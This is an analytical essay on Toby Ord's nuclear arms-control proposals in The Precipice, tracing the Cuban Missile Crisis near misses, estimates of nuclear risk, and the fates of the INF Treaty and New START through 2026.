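# Toby Ord's nuclear policy proposals in The Precipice: the INF Treaty, New START and hair-trigger alert

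## What Ord recommended, and why

In March 2020 Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Appendix F, at the end of the book, lists more than fifty things that governments and researchers could do about it. Seven concern nuclear weapons, and in three of these Ord asks states to change how they limit or handle their missiles.

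Ord's first recommendation was to "Restart the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)". In that treaty, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. His second was to "Renew the New START arms control treaty, due to expire in February 2021". By 2020, New START was the only treaty capping the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. His third was to "Take US ICBMs off hair-trigger alert (officially called Launch on Warning)". ICBMs are intercontinental ballistic missiles, which the United States keeps in silos on land. Critics call keeping them ready to launch within minutes of an order "hair-trigger alert". This differs slightly from launch on warning, which means firing them after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land.

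The other four nuclear entries concern inspections and research rather than missiles. One would give the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, more capacity to check that states keep their safeguards agreements. The other three are proposals for research on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere.

The three missile proposals required different degrees of cooperation between the United States and Russia. The INF Treaty had already ended when the book came out. After a Russian breach, the United States formally withdrew on 2 August 2019, as Countryman and Reif (2019) note in *Intermediate-Range Missiles Are the Wrong Weapon for Today’s Security Challenges*. Restarting it would have required both governments to return to a treaty that Russia had broken and the United States had left. New START was still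 in force but had an expiry date, and the two governments only had to agree to extend it. No treaty set the alert status of US ICBMs, so a US president could change it without Russia's agreement.

The United States and Russia renewed New START in 2021, but it expired in February 2026, and they never revived the INF Treaty. The three proposals are therefore fair test cases for what makes policies against existential risk tractable in general. Tractability here means how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would solve.

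### The Saturday in 1962

Ord opens the book with 27 October 1962, the worst day of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Two weeks earlier, American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles being installed in Cuba. The United States had blockaded the island, drawn up plans to invade it and raised its nuclear forces to DEFCON 2, one step below war. On the 27th, an American warship found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped low-explosive depth charges to force it to surface. The crew had been out of radio contact for days and did not know whether war had begun. The ventilation had failed, the temperature ran from 45 to 60 °C, and men were fainting. The submarine carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare it.

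In Ord's telling, Savitsky got the consent he needed from the boat's political officer, who held half of the firing key. On the flotilla's other three submarines, that would have been enough to fire. But B-59 also happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused consent and persuaded the captain to surface.

On the same day, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had already decided that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the site responsible, but Kennedy held back. Some of them were urging an invasion. The US government did not know that the Soviet troops an invasion would have met had close to a hundred tactical nuclear warheads, short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that people generally agree the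 crisis was the closest the world has come to nuclear war, and adds that most accounts still miss some of the weapons on both sides.

How close B-59 itself came to firing is harder to say. Nobody disputes the nuclear torpedo or the depth charges, but the account of Savitsky's outburst in the control room comes mainly from one officer aboard, Vadim Orlov. He told the story about forty years later, and other veterans of the submarine mission have questioned it. Accounts also differ on whose consent the captain needed. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes a vote among three officers and doesn't suggest that the third was there by chance. That detail matters because Ord credits the outcome to "the purest luck", and it was luck only if the consent of two officers would have been enough to fire the torpedo on any of the sister boats. Ord allows that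 Savitsky might not have gone through with the launch.

A second story in the book has weaker support. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists it among the book's most surprising facts and attributes it to a US airman who claimed to have witnessed it. The airman, John Bordne, served with a missile unit on Okinawa. According to the account carried by History News Network, crews there received an order during the crisis to launch 32 nuclear missiles, and all the codes matched. The senior officer on the shift, Captain Bassett, held off and sought confirmation. When one lieutenant rejected Bassett's authority and told his crew to proceed, Bassett sent two armed airmen to shoot him if he went on.

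Ota (2015), in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, brought the episode to a wider public. But Behind the Black's *The Okinawa missiles of October* points out that Bordne knew about the lieutenant from hearing one side of a telephone call. Nobody has confirmed the story, and other veterans of the same missile force reject it, so it is best treated as a claim and not used as evidence.

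### What near misses prove

A near miss is an event that could have led to nuclear war but did not. It may be a decision in a crisis, like Arkhipov's, or a false alarm, in which a warning system wrongly indicates incoming missiles. Several false alarms followed between 1979 and 1995.

Ord concludes that "We were lucky, that Saturday in 1962", and that nobody can count on luck forever. One could argue instead that a near miss shows a safeguard working, so a long list of them should reassure us. Kennedy did not bomb the missile site. Arkhipov said no, and if the three-officer version is right, the Soviet navy had given him a say for exactly that purpose. Kennedy and Khrushchev also learned from the episode how slow and dangerous it was to exchange messages, so they set up a direct link between their capitals.

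In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives reasons to doubt that safeguards reliably catch dangerous mistakes. One of his cases, retold by Arms Control Wonk, took place at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where an Atlas ICBM was ready for a test launch when the Cuban Missile Crisis began. The base put nuclear warheads on its other test missiles, then launched the Atlas as scheduled, and no safeguard stopped it. As far as anyone knows, the launch had no consequences because the Soviet Union either didn't notice it or didn't mistake it for an attack.

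We can learn a little about the risk of nuclear war from how long the world has gone without one. If the chance had been 5 per cent every year, the odds of getting from late 1945 to 2020 without a nuclear war would have been about 2 per cent, so that rate looks too high. The odds would have been 47 per cent at a constant 1 per cent a year, and 96 per cent at 0.05 per cent. Seventy-five years is too short a period to distinguish between those two rates, though one is twenty times the other.

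In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war from the historical record by breaking the path to war into steps. He counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a crisis on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and put the chance that such an event would grow into a crisis at one in three. He then guessed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis would lead someone to use a nuclear weapon, and another 10 to 50 per cent chance that first use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of full-scale war of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, or roughly 2 to 39 per cent over a century.

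In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled only launches in response to false alarms. They combined the rate of alarms with the chance that leaders believe one and act on it. Their estimates of the yearly probability of such a launch span more than a factor of a hundred.

Both studies base the early factors on history and the late ones on judgement, and the late ones are what people disagree about when they argue over luck. Near misses are therefore good evidence that governments keep getting into situations that could lead to war, but poor evidence about the last step. This may matter less for policy than it seems. Whether luck or good sense prevented war in 1962, somebody had time to argue, so a measure that gives people more time looks sensible either way.

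### One in a thousand

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, which many readers find surprisingly low. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he got this figure by multiplying two guesses, a roughly 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that period and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He had expected a higher number before he did the research.

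Ord was swayed by how hard it is to construct a scenario in which nobody recovers. Nuclear winter is the main known mechanism, but Ord found that the scientists now working on it do not suggest it would kill everyone, and say so when asked. Carl Sagan, who helped originate the idea, thought that it could. New Zealand and south-east Australia are coastal, have fish, and are mostly not targets. Ord sees no clear reason why industrial society in New Zealand should stop, even without new microprocessors from China. Even a total collapse of civilisation might not be permanent, since civilisation has arisen independently more than five times.

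Most of the remaining 2 per cent accounts for possibilities nobody has modelled. Nobody proposed nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear age, and Ord suspects there may be more such surprises. He also worries that a future arms race could multiply the arsenals by ten or a hundred. He returned to this point in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He had not rated the risk higher partly because no known scientific pathway led from a war with existing arsenals to human extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow and concluded that "nuclear risk is up".

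War between great powers also raises existential risk indirectly, and by Ord's estimates this is the larger effect. He calls such a war a risk factor, meaning that it can make other disasters more likely even if it doesn't end humanity itself. He estimates that it adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war. The Cold War illustrates one mechanism. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, an essay on the subject, notes that it sped up rocketry and filled stockpiles with thousands of nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* adds that international tension makes other global problems worse well before any fighting starts. If so, an arms treaty might do as much good by keeping two governments talking as by removing missiles.

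### How he chose

Ord was frank with Wiblin and colleagues about being less sure of his policy proposals than of his research proposals. Bad policy is easy to invent, he said, and it is even easier for an academic to write down something that no government could adopt. He had also noticed that people who diagnose a big problem well often grab the most obvious solution and promote it without much thought. He wanted the book to last. So he kept to proposals that were "not that outlandish", and gave the renewal of New START and of the INF Treaty as his first examples. (He added that governments had let the INF Treaty expire, which is a slip. It had no expiry date, and the United States left it.)

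This explains why the proposals are safe to recommend, but it does not show that extra effort would bring them about. For that, Ord offered a general method. He compares whole problems by their importance (how much risk there is), tractability (how far effort reduces it) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on it). Then he considers the particular opportunity, because some are a hundred times better than others, and the skills of the person who might take it. The product is a very rough estimate of cost-effectiveness.

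Discussing climate change, Ord also cautioned that a highly tractable problem that millions of people care about may well get solved without you. If they all care and governments are still slow to act, that is a sign that the problem is not tractable after all. This reasoning applies just as well to a treaty renewal that many arms-control specialists already wanted.

### What readers made of the list

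On 29 May 2020, Sanjay (2020) quoted the three missile proposals in *Projects tackling nuclear risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. Sanjay was considering donating a low five-figure sum and asked who was working on the proposals. Respondents named two American non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also hosted Ord for a seminar on the book, as Lacey reports in *Risky Business*. Three and a half years later, another donor, Eure (2023), was surprised to find no list of recommendations on the forum and asked for suggestions in *Where should I give to help prevent nuclear war?*. Respondents named two grant-making funds.

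Meanwhile, the field of nuclear peace and arms reduction had shrunk. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of its funding, had pulled out, and Ord reports that experts were leaving for other careers. He credits work in the field with helping to persuade the US government to create New START. By his own method, the problem had become more neglected. But neither donor learned how much a given sum would raise the chance of any of the three proposals being adopted.

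Other readers took the opposite message from the book. A post on the same forum, *Are we already past the precipice*, drew the complaint that Ord's risk estimates, 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, had given people an excuse to dismiss nuclear war.

In comments he wrote in April 2020 and later posted as *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, Michael Aird liked Ord's list but was puzzled by how the recommendations were divided among the risks. For example, Ord gives a 1 in 50 chance to what he calls other anthropogenic risks, such as nanotechnology and dystopian regimes, but makes no specific recommendation for them.

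| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Specific entries in Appendix F |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 6 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Apart from the row with the zero, the number of entries rises as the risk falls. Aird suggests this is probably because Ord wanted concrete proposals that someone could act on at once, and it is much less clear what those would be for the stranger risks. That seems right, and it is a fair defence as long as nobody takes the length of a section as a guide to how resources should be divided. Aird still expects that anyone who tried could come up with some such proposals for dystopias and nanotechnology.

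A related complaint is that the nuclear entries name particular treaties and missiles, while the four on artificial intelligence are as general as "Explore options for the governance of advanced AI". Ord could ask governments to renew treaties that arms controllers had produced over half a century, but in 2020 there was no AI treaty to list. The next year, *Future proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021, with a co-author) made more specific recommendations to British policymakers on AI, biosecurity, risk management and research funding.

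Vasco Grilo's objection goes to the 1 in 1,000 itself. Grilo, a contractor for a group that studies how to feed people after disasters, calculated the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (2024) and got about 6 in a trillion. Ord's figure, spread evenly over a century, is 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1.7 million times as high. Grilo multiplied three numbers:

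- a 1.31 per cent yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus;
- a 4.22 per cent chance that the world then grows too little food, from a simulation of how many warheads would hit cities and how much soot would rise;
- a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage ends in extinction, on the ground that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

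He then took the geometric mean of the product and a far smaller figure derived from deaths in past wars.

The last of the three numbers looks the weakest, as readers said in comments on the published version, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*. A species' ordinary lifespan is poor evidence of its chances in a famine after a nuclear war. Grilo answered that only such a famine would put humans in the position of an ordinary mammal. Another commenter argued that an estimate has to average over one's doubts about the model, so anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance that the risk is above 1 in 100,000 cannot consistently put it below 1 in a million. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave estimates of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 that were far closer to Ord's. The median was 0.074 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction,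 and 0.55 per cent among specialists.

The best reply to Grilo, though, came from a commenter in the same discussion, who agreed that Ord's figure is too high as an estimate of direct extinction but held that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A war that wrecked the present nuclear powers could end international cooperation, release hidden stocks of biological weapons or leave a dictatorship in charge of the future. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, adds that the direct risk need not stay low. The world had about 14,000 nuclear weapons when he wrote and more than 70,000 at the Cold War's peak, and it could now afford far more. Grilo himself says a crucial question is whether near-term extinction is the right thing to measure. If it is not, the value of Ord's three proposals depends on whether they would have made a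 war less likely or an arms race smaller, and we cannot judge that from a low extinction figure.

It is more useful to ask who had to agree to each proposal, what stood in the way, what happened, and how it would have lowered the risk, since the size of the risk cannot settle how good the proposal was. A proposal could lower the risk by reducing the number of weapons, allowing more time to decide, or giving two governments less reason to fear each other.

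## Restarting the INF Treaty

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty seven months before Ord asked governments to restart it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect the following June. Each side then had three years to destroy its missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, along with their launchers and support equipment.

### What the treaty banned

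The ban covered ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel in the first few minutes and then coast, and cruise missiles, which fly like pilotless aircraft. The treaty text, published with an official history in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, defines both without mentioning the type of warhead, so the ban also covered conventional missiles, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) confirms. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal, as did the missiles of every other country.

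The dispute behind the treaty began in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union introduced the SS-20, a mobile, easily hidden missile that carried three warheads and could fly 5,000 km. In 1979 NATO offered Moscow talks but also planned to put 572 US missiles in Western Europe from December 1983. Of these, 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest were cruise missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, just before the deployment was due to start. Talks resumed in 1985, and in July 1987 Gorbachev agreed that neither side would keep any such missiles anywhere in the world.

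By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. According to the encyclopedia entry *INF Treaty*, 846 were American and 1,846 were Soviet.

For verification, each government declared the number and location of its missiles, launchers and bases, and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the figures, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to confirm that closed bases had stayed closed. They could also inspect declared sites at short notice. American inspectors kept a permanent watch on the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, because the factory could still legally make a missile with a stage that looked like a banned one. Soviet inspectors had a similar right at the American plant that had made the Pershing's rocket motors.

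The ban had no end date, but according to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the inspections stopped on 31 May 2001. After that, each side had to rely on its own satellites and spies.

### Flight time and time to decide

A ballistic missile's flight time depends mainly on how far it travels. A missile going 1,800 km, roughly the maximum range of a Pershing II, climbs about 420 km and lands after 11 minutes. An ICBM going 10,000 km climbs about 1,300 km and lands after 32 minutes. These figures assume the path that needs the least launch speed, and they ignore air resistance and the few minutes of powered flight.

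Suppose a government needs five minutes to detect an attack and report it to the leader, and another five to pass on an order and launch. These are rough guesses, but they show how much the difference matters.

| Missile and distance | Flight time | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pershing II, 1,800 km | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| SS-20 from the western Soviet Union, 2,000 km | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
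| SS-20 at full range, 5,000 km | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| ICBM, 10,000 km | 32 minutes | 22 minutes |

The treaty did not give everyone this extra time. The Pershing II threatened Soviet territory and the SS-20 threatened European and Asian capitals, but the SS-20 could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so a US president had about as long to decide after 1991 as before. Submarines close to a coast could also still deliver warheads about as fast as a Pershing II.

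Four-fifths of the missiles that NATO planned in 1979 were cruise missiles, which are far slower than an ICBM. At around 900 km an hour, they take two hours to cover 1,800 km. They are dangerous because they fly low and radar may miss them. Banning them removes a possible means of surprise attack, but it does not add time to respond in the way that banning the Pershing II does.

### How it ended

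Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* traces Russian doubts to March 2005, when Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov sounded out his American counterpart about a possible withdrawal. Russian leaders complained that other countries near their borders could build missiles that the treaty banned Russia from building.

In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km, and that the two tests together had given it a mobile missile with a banned range.

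Russia denied this. It put the missile on display in January 2019 and gave its maximum range as 480 km. It also accused the United States of breaching the treaty. The most serious accusation concerned the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania. Ships use the same launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The US government replied that the Romanian version could not fire Tomahawks.

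NATO's members backed the American finding, but Washington never published the test data, and nobody still had the right to inspect the missile. The Russian counter-charge also has some merit, because the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk-41 launcher sixteen days after leaving the treaty, though that doesn't show that the Romanian site ever held a Tomahawk.

China gave the Trump administration another reason to leave the treaty. China had never signed it, and most Chinese missiles were of a kind it would have banned. The Pentagon estimates that China has well over a thousand ballistic missiles in the range the treaty covered, more than the United States destroyed under it. American planners wanted similar weapons in Asia, and would have wanted them even if Russia had complied fully.

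### The missiles since 2019

After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did so first. NATO declined to make the same pledge because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile and a freeze would leave Russia ahead. Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. The Foreign Ministry, in a statement carried by the state news agency TASS, gave Western missile deployments as the reason. According to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025), the ministry cited American plans to station two systems in Germany. These were Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawk and SM-6 missiles, and Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reports that the ministry also complained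 that NATO had never matched Russia's restraint.

Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports that the United States maintained it was still keeping to the treaty's limits. Both governments' claims are doubtful, because the US Army had taken a Typhon to the Philippines in April 2024, and Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that November.

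Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, says the Oreshnik is probably the first two stages of an ICBM with a new payload, either up to six nuclear warheads or containers of metal darts. Its range with several warheads is around 3,500 km. Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify its likely base in Belarus, a disused airfield 5 km from the Russian border. The main clue was a rebuilt railhead of the kind Russia's nuclear missile forces use. Berlin is about 1,200 km from the base, a flight time of roughly nine minutes by the calculation above. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, reports that Ukraine's intelligence chief also says units of an Oreshnik brigade are in Belarus.

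The American missiles that Russia had complained about never reached Germany. In May 2026 the Trump administration effectively shelved the plan to deploy them, which *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (Höller, 2026) describes as a stopgap until Europe had its own missiles. Two months later Germany agreed to buy Tomahawks and Typhon launchers instead, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Germany's first Tomahawk is expected in 2031, according to internal documents reported in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

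Europeans are also developing their own long-range missiles. Six countries are working on them together, and Britain and Germany are designing one with a range of more than 2,000 km. YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that most of the new European missiles are due from 2027.

Even a brief deployment of a launcher can now set back diplomacy. In September 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry condemned the United States for deploying a Mk-41-based system in Norway, saying that such steps "reset to zero" the conditions for talks on strategic issues, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia warns US over missile system deployment in Norway*. The Norwegian military said the launcher had been in the country for a couple of hours during an exercise before being flown out, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Russland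 kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*.

By November the tone was a little better. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by Russian state media, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reports that European diplomats told the *Financial Times* their governments would discuss limits on missile deployments with Russia. Nobody had opened negotiations on a new INF Treaty.

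### What a restart would require

A revived treaty would probably count as a new one under American law, in which case it would need 67 Senate votes (the original got 93). Russia would have to destroy its 9M729 and Oreshnik missiles, and the United States its Typhon and Dark Eagle systems. The two countries would also need a new inspection system, since the old one lapsed in 2001. Ukraine is a further complication because the United States treated it as a Soviet successor under the treaty, and it now builds long-range missiles to fire at Russia.

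Germany's Tomahawks would revive a problem from the original INF negotiations. In 1987 West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles with American warheads, and the Soviet Union wanted those warheads included in the treaty. The United States refused to negotiate over another country's missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by promising to scrap the missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs. A chancellor today would have to make the same kind of promise about weapons that Germany is buying to close what Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls "a critical strategic gap". China would still be outside the treaty. The United States wants to bring it into talks, which the Russian Foreign Ministry calls "unrealistic".

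### Narrower substitutes

A regional ban would avoid the China problem by keeping the missiles out of Europe without restricting them in Asia. Russia proposed a similar ban in December 2021. Under its draft, which the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* quotes, neither country would deploy such missiles abroad, or at home within reach of the other's territory. This would have favored Russia, because American missiles would have been banned from Europe while Russian ones could have stayed within range of Berlin and Warsaw, which are not on American territory. A fairer version would also have to keep Russian missiles out of range of NATO's European members. But mobile missiles could be moved back within range in a crisis, which is one reason the United States insisted on worldwide limits in the 1980s.

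Banning only nuclear-armed versions would require NATO to give up very little. *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe* (Gould, 2021) reports that members were already preparing to oppose ground-based nuclear missiles in Europe in June 2021. However, such a ban would be much harder to verify. Under the 1987 rules, finding one banned missile was enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who found an Oreshnik would also have to determine which warhead it carried, and Russia could change the warhead later.

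A verified moratorium looks like the most practical option. It needs no Senate vote, and either side can leave if the other cheats. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and proposed mutual inspections, which would have covered the Russian missiles in Kaliningrad and the American launchers in Romania. NATO dismissed the offer as not credible. The allies had reason to be suspicious, but inspections were the obvious way to test the offer.

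### Did losing the treaty make war more likely?

Those who regret the treaty's loss point to shorter warning times and to missiles whose warheads nobody can identify in flight. Ground launchers are also tempting targets. Russia says it would target American ones in a war, and NATO reportedly plans to hit bases and depots inside Russia if attacked. Each side would then have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. The US government may share some of this worry. Europe Sun's *US backs out of Germany-Tomahawk missile deal over Russia fears* repeats the Russian outlet RT's account of a Politico report that the Pentagon dropped the German deployment partly for fear of provoking Russia.

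Supporters of the new missiles reply that Russia already has them, and that NATO would invite attack if it had none. They add that conventional missiles would let the alliance hit back without using nuclear weapons. They can also point out that the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate such missiles only after the United States had deployed its Pershings in Europe. But Gorbachev had also come to power by then, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

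Each side has a point about a different weapon. Tomahawks are slow and conventionally armed, so the case for deploying them as a deterrent is fairly good. The Oreshnik can hit a European capital with nuclear warheads in minutes and is the clearest example of the kind of weapon the treaty kept out of Europe. A limit on fast missiles alone would restore most of the decision time leaders have lost and require less of NATO than reviving the full treaty.

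Ord's proposal to restart the INF Treaty would have required both Trump and Putin to reverse course, and two-thirds of the Senate to trust Russia while the dispute over its 9M729 missile remained unresolved. A restart could have reduced nuclear risk by removing weapons and giving Russian and European leaders more time to decide, but a donor or campaigner in 2020 had almost no way to bring it about. Pressing NATO to accept Putin's offer of inspections would have been a better use of their effort. NATO would have lost very little if Russia had then refused to let inspectors in.

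## Renewing New START

New START limited the strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each can strike the other's homeland. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. When *The Precipice* came out, the treaty had eleven months left. Both countries already met its limits, so renewing it would not require either to scrap any missiles.

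### The limits and the counting rules

Each country could have up to:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not.

The last limit stopped either side from keeping hundreds of spare launchers that it could quickly fill. Both countries had seven years to meet these limits, and both did so by the February 2018 deadline (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2019).

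Article III of New START (text in NTI's *New START Treaty*) counted every warhead actually on a missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. In 2009, for example, Russia had 31 Tu-95 bombers of a version that can carry 16 nuclear cruise missiles each. Under New START, those bombers would have counted as 31 warheads, although they could carry 496.

Critics objected to this rule. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that a country already near the bottom of the range set by the previous treaty would have to remove only about 150 warheads, and that the bomber rule might let it remove even fewer. The arithmetic is right, but bombers take hours to arrive, and a government can call them back. The United States has also kept its bombers' nuclear weapons in storage since 1992, so the rule normally counted one warhead for each bomber even though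 the bombers weren't carrying any.

To verify compliance, the two governments exchanged data on their weapons every six months, as they had under the INF Treaty. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a new missile leaving its factory. They had sent more than 2,300 of these notifications by 2012, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, sometimes with only 32 hours' notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried. The inspections mattered most for the 1,550-warhead limit, because satellites can count silos and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile.

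### Why the extension was easy

New START allowed one extension of up to five years if both governments agreed. The US Senate had already accepted that clause when it approved the treaty in 2010, by 71 votes to 26, so the president could extend the treaty without another Senate vote. Russia needed its parliament's approval, which was never in doubt once Putin wanted the extension.

Donald Trump was the obstacle to extending the treaty. Putin raised an extension in their first phone call, in February 2017, and Trump dismissed the treaty as one of Obama's bad deals. His officials wanted a broader agreement that would cover China and all of Russia's nuclear weapons. At a Senate hearing in May 2019, they could not explain why China, with around 300 warheads, would join talks with two countries that had several thousand each. Russia also had conditions at first, and in March 2019 its ambassador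 said it would not discuss an extension until the United States had dealt with complaints about how it converted old launchers. By December, Putin was offering to extend the treaty immediately and unchanged.

In late 2020, the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia would freeze its warheads and accept new verification. Russia said in October that it could accept a one-year freeze, but the two sides never agreed on how to check it. Trump then lost the election, and Joe Biden took office with 16 days left on the treaty. Biden agreed to a full five-year extension in a call with Putin on 26 January 2021. Russia's parliament approved the extension the next day, and the United States completed the formalities on 3 February, two days before the deadline.

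Ord had called for this, but so had many members of Congress and most arms-control specialists. There is no evidence that his book influenced either government. The outcome probably depended on the election, since the treaty might have received a short extension or none if Trump had won.

### What the five years bought

Both countries had stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed, even after the extension. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access. In November it called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. The US government then declared that it could not certify Russia's compliance, the Arms Control Association reports.

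On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing the British and French arsenals, which the treaty did not cover, and Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data in return and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The U.S. State Department (2023) said that the United States still kept to the central limits, and the U.S. State Department (2025) said that Russia had repeatedly said it would too.

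The extension therefore allowed four more six-monthly data exchanges and about two years of notifications. For the next three years, each side had to rely on its own intelligence. In the last figures both countries supplied, from September 2022, Russia had 1,549 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and the United States had 1,420. American officials later found no large-scale Russian breach of the limits, but they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts.

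Some supporters of the extension wanted to use the time to negotiate a successor treaty. American and Russian officials met three times to discuss strategic stability, but the United States broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In 2023 the United States offered to discuss a new framework without preconditions, and Russia declined, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

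### The end in February 2026

The treaty did not allow a second extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026), but the two countries could still keep to its limits voluntarily. In September 2025 Putin offered to do this for a year if the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the balance between them. Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea. In January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." It expired on 5 February, and Russia had still received no formal answer to Putin's offer.

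That day Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months while they began talks on a new treaty. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but US officials did not. DeCamp (2026) notes in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that US officials later denied that any informal agreement existed. The negotiators probably discussed an understanding that neither president ever publicly adopted.

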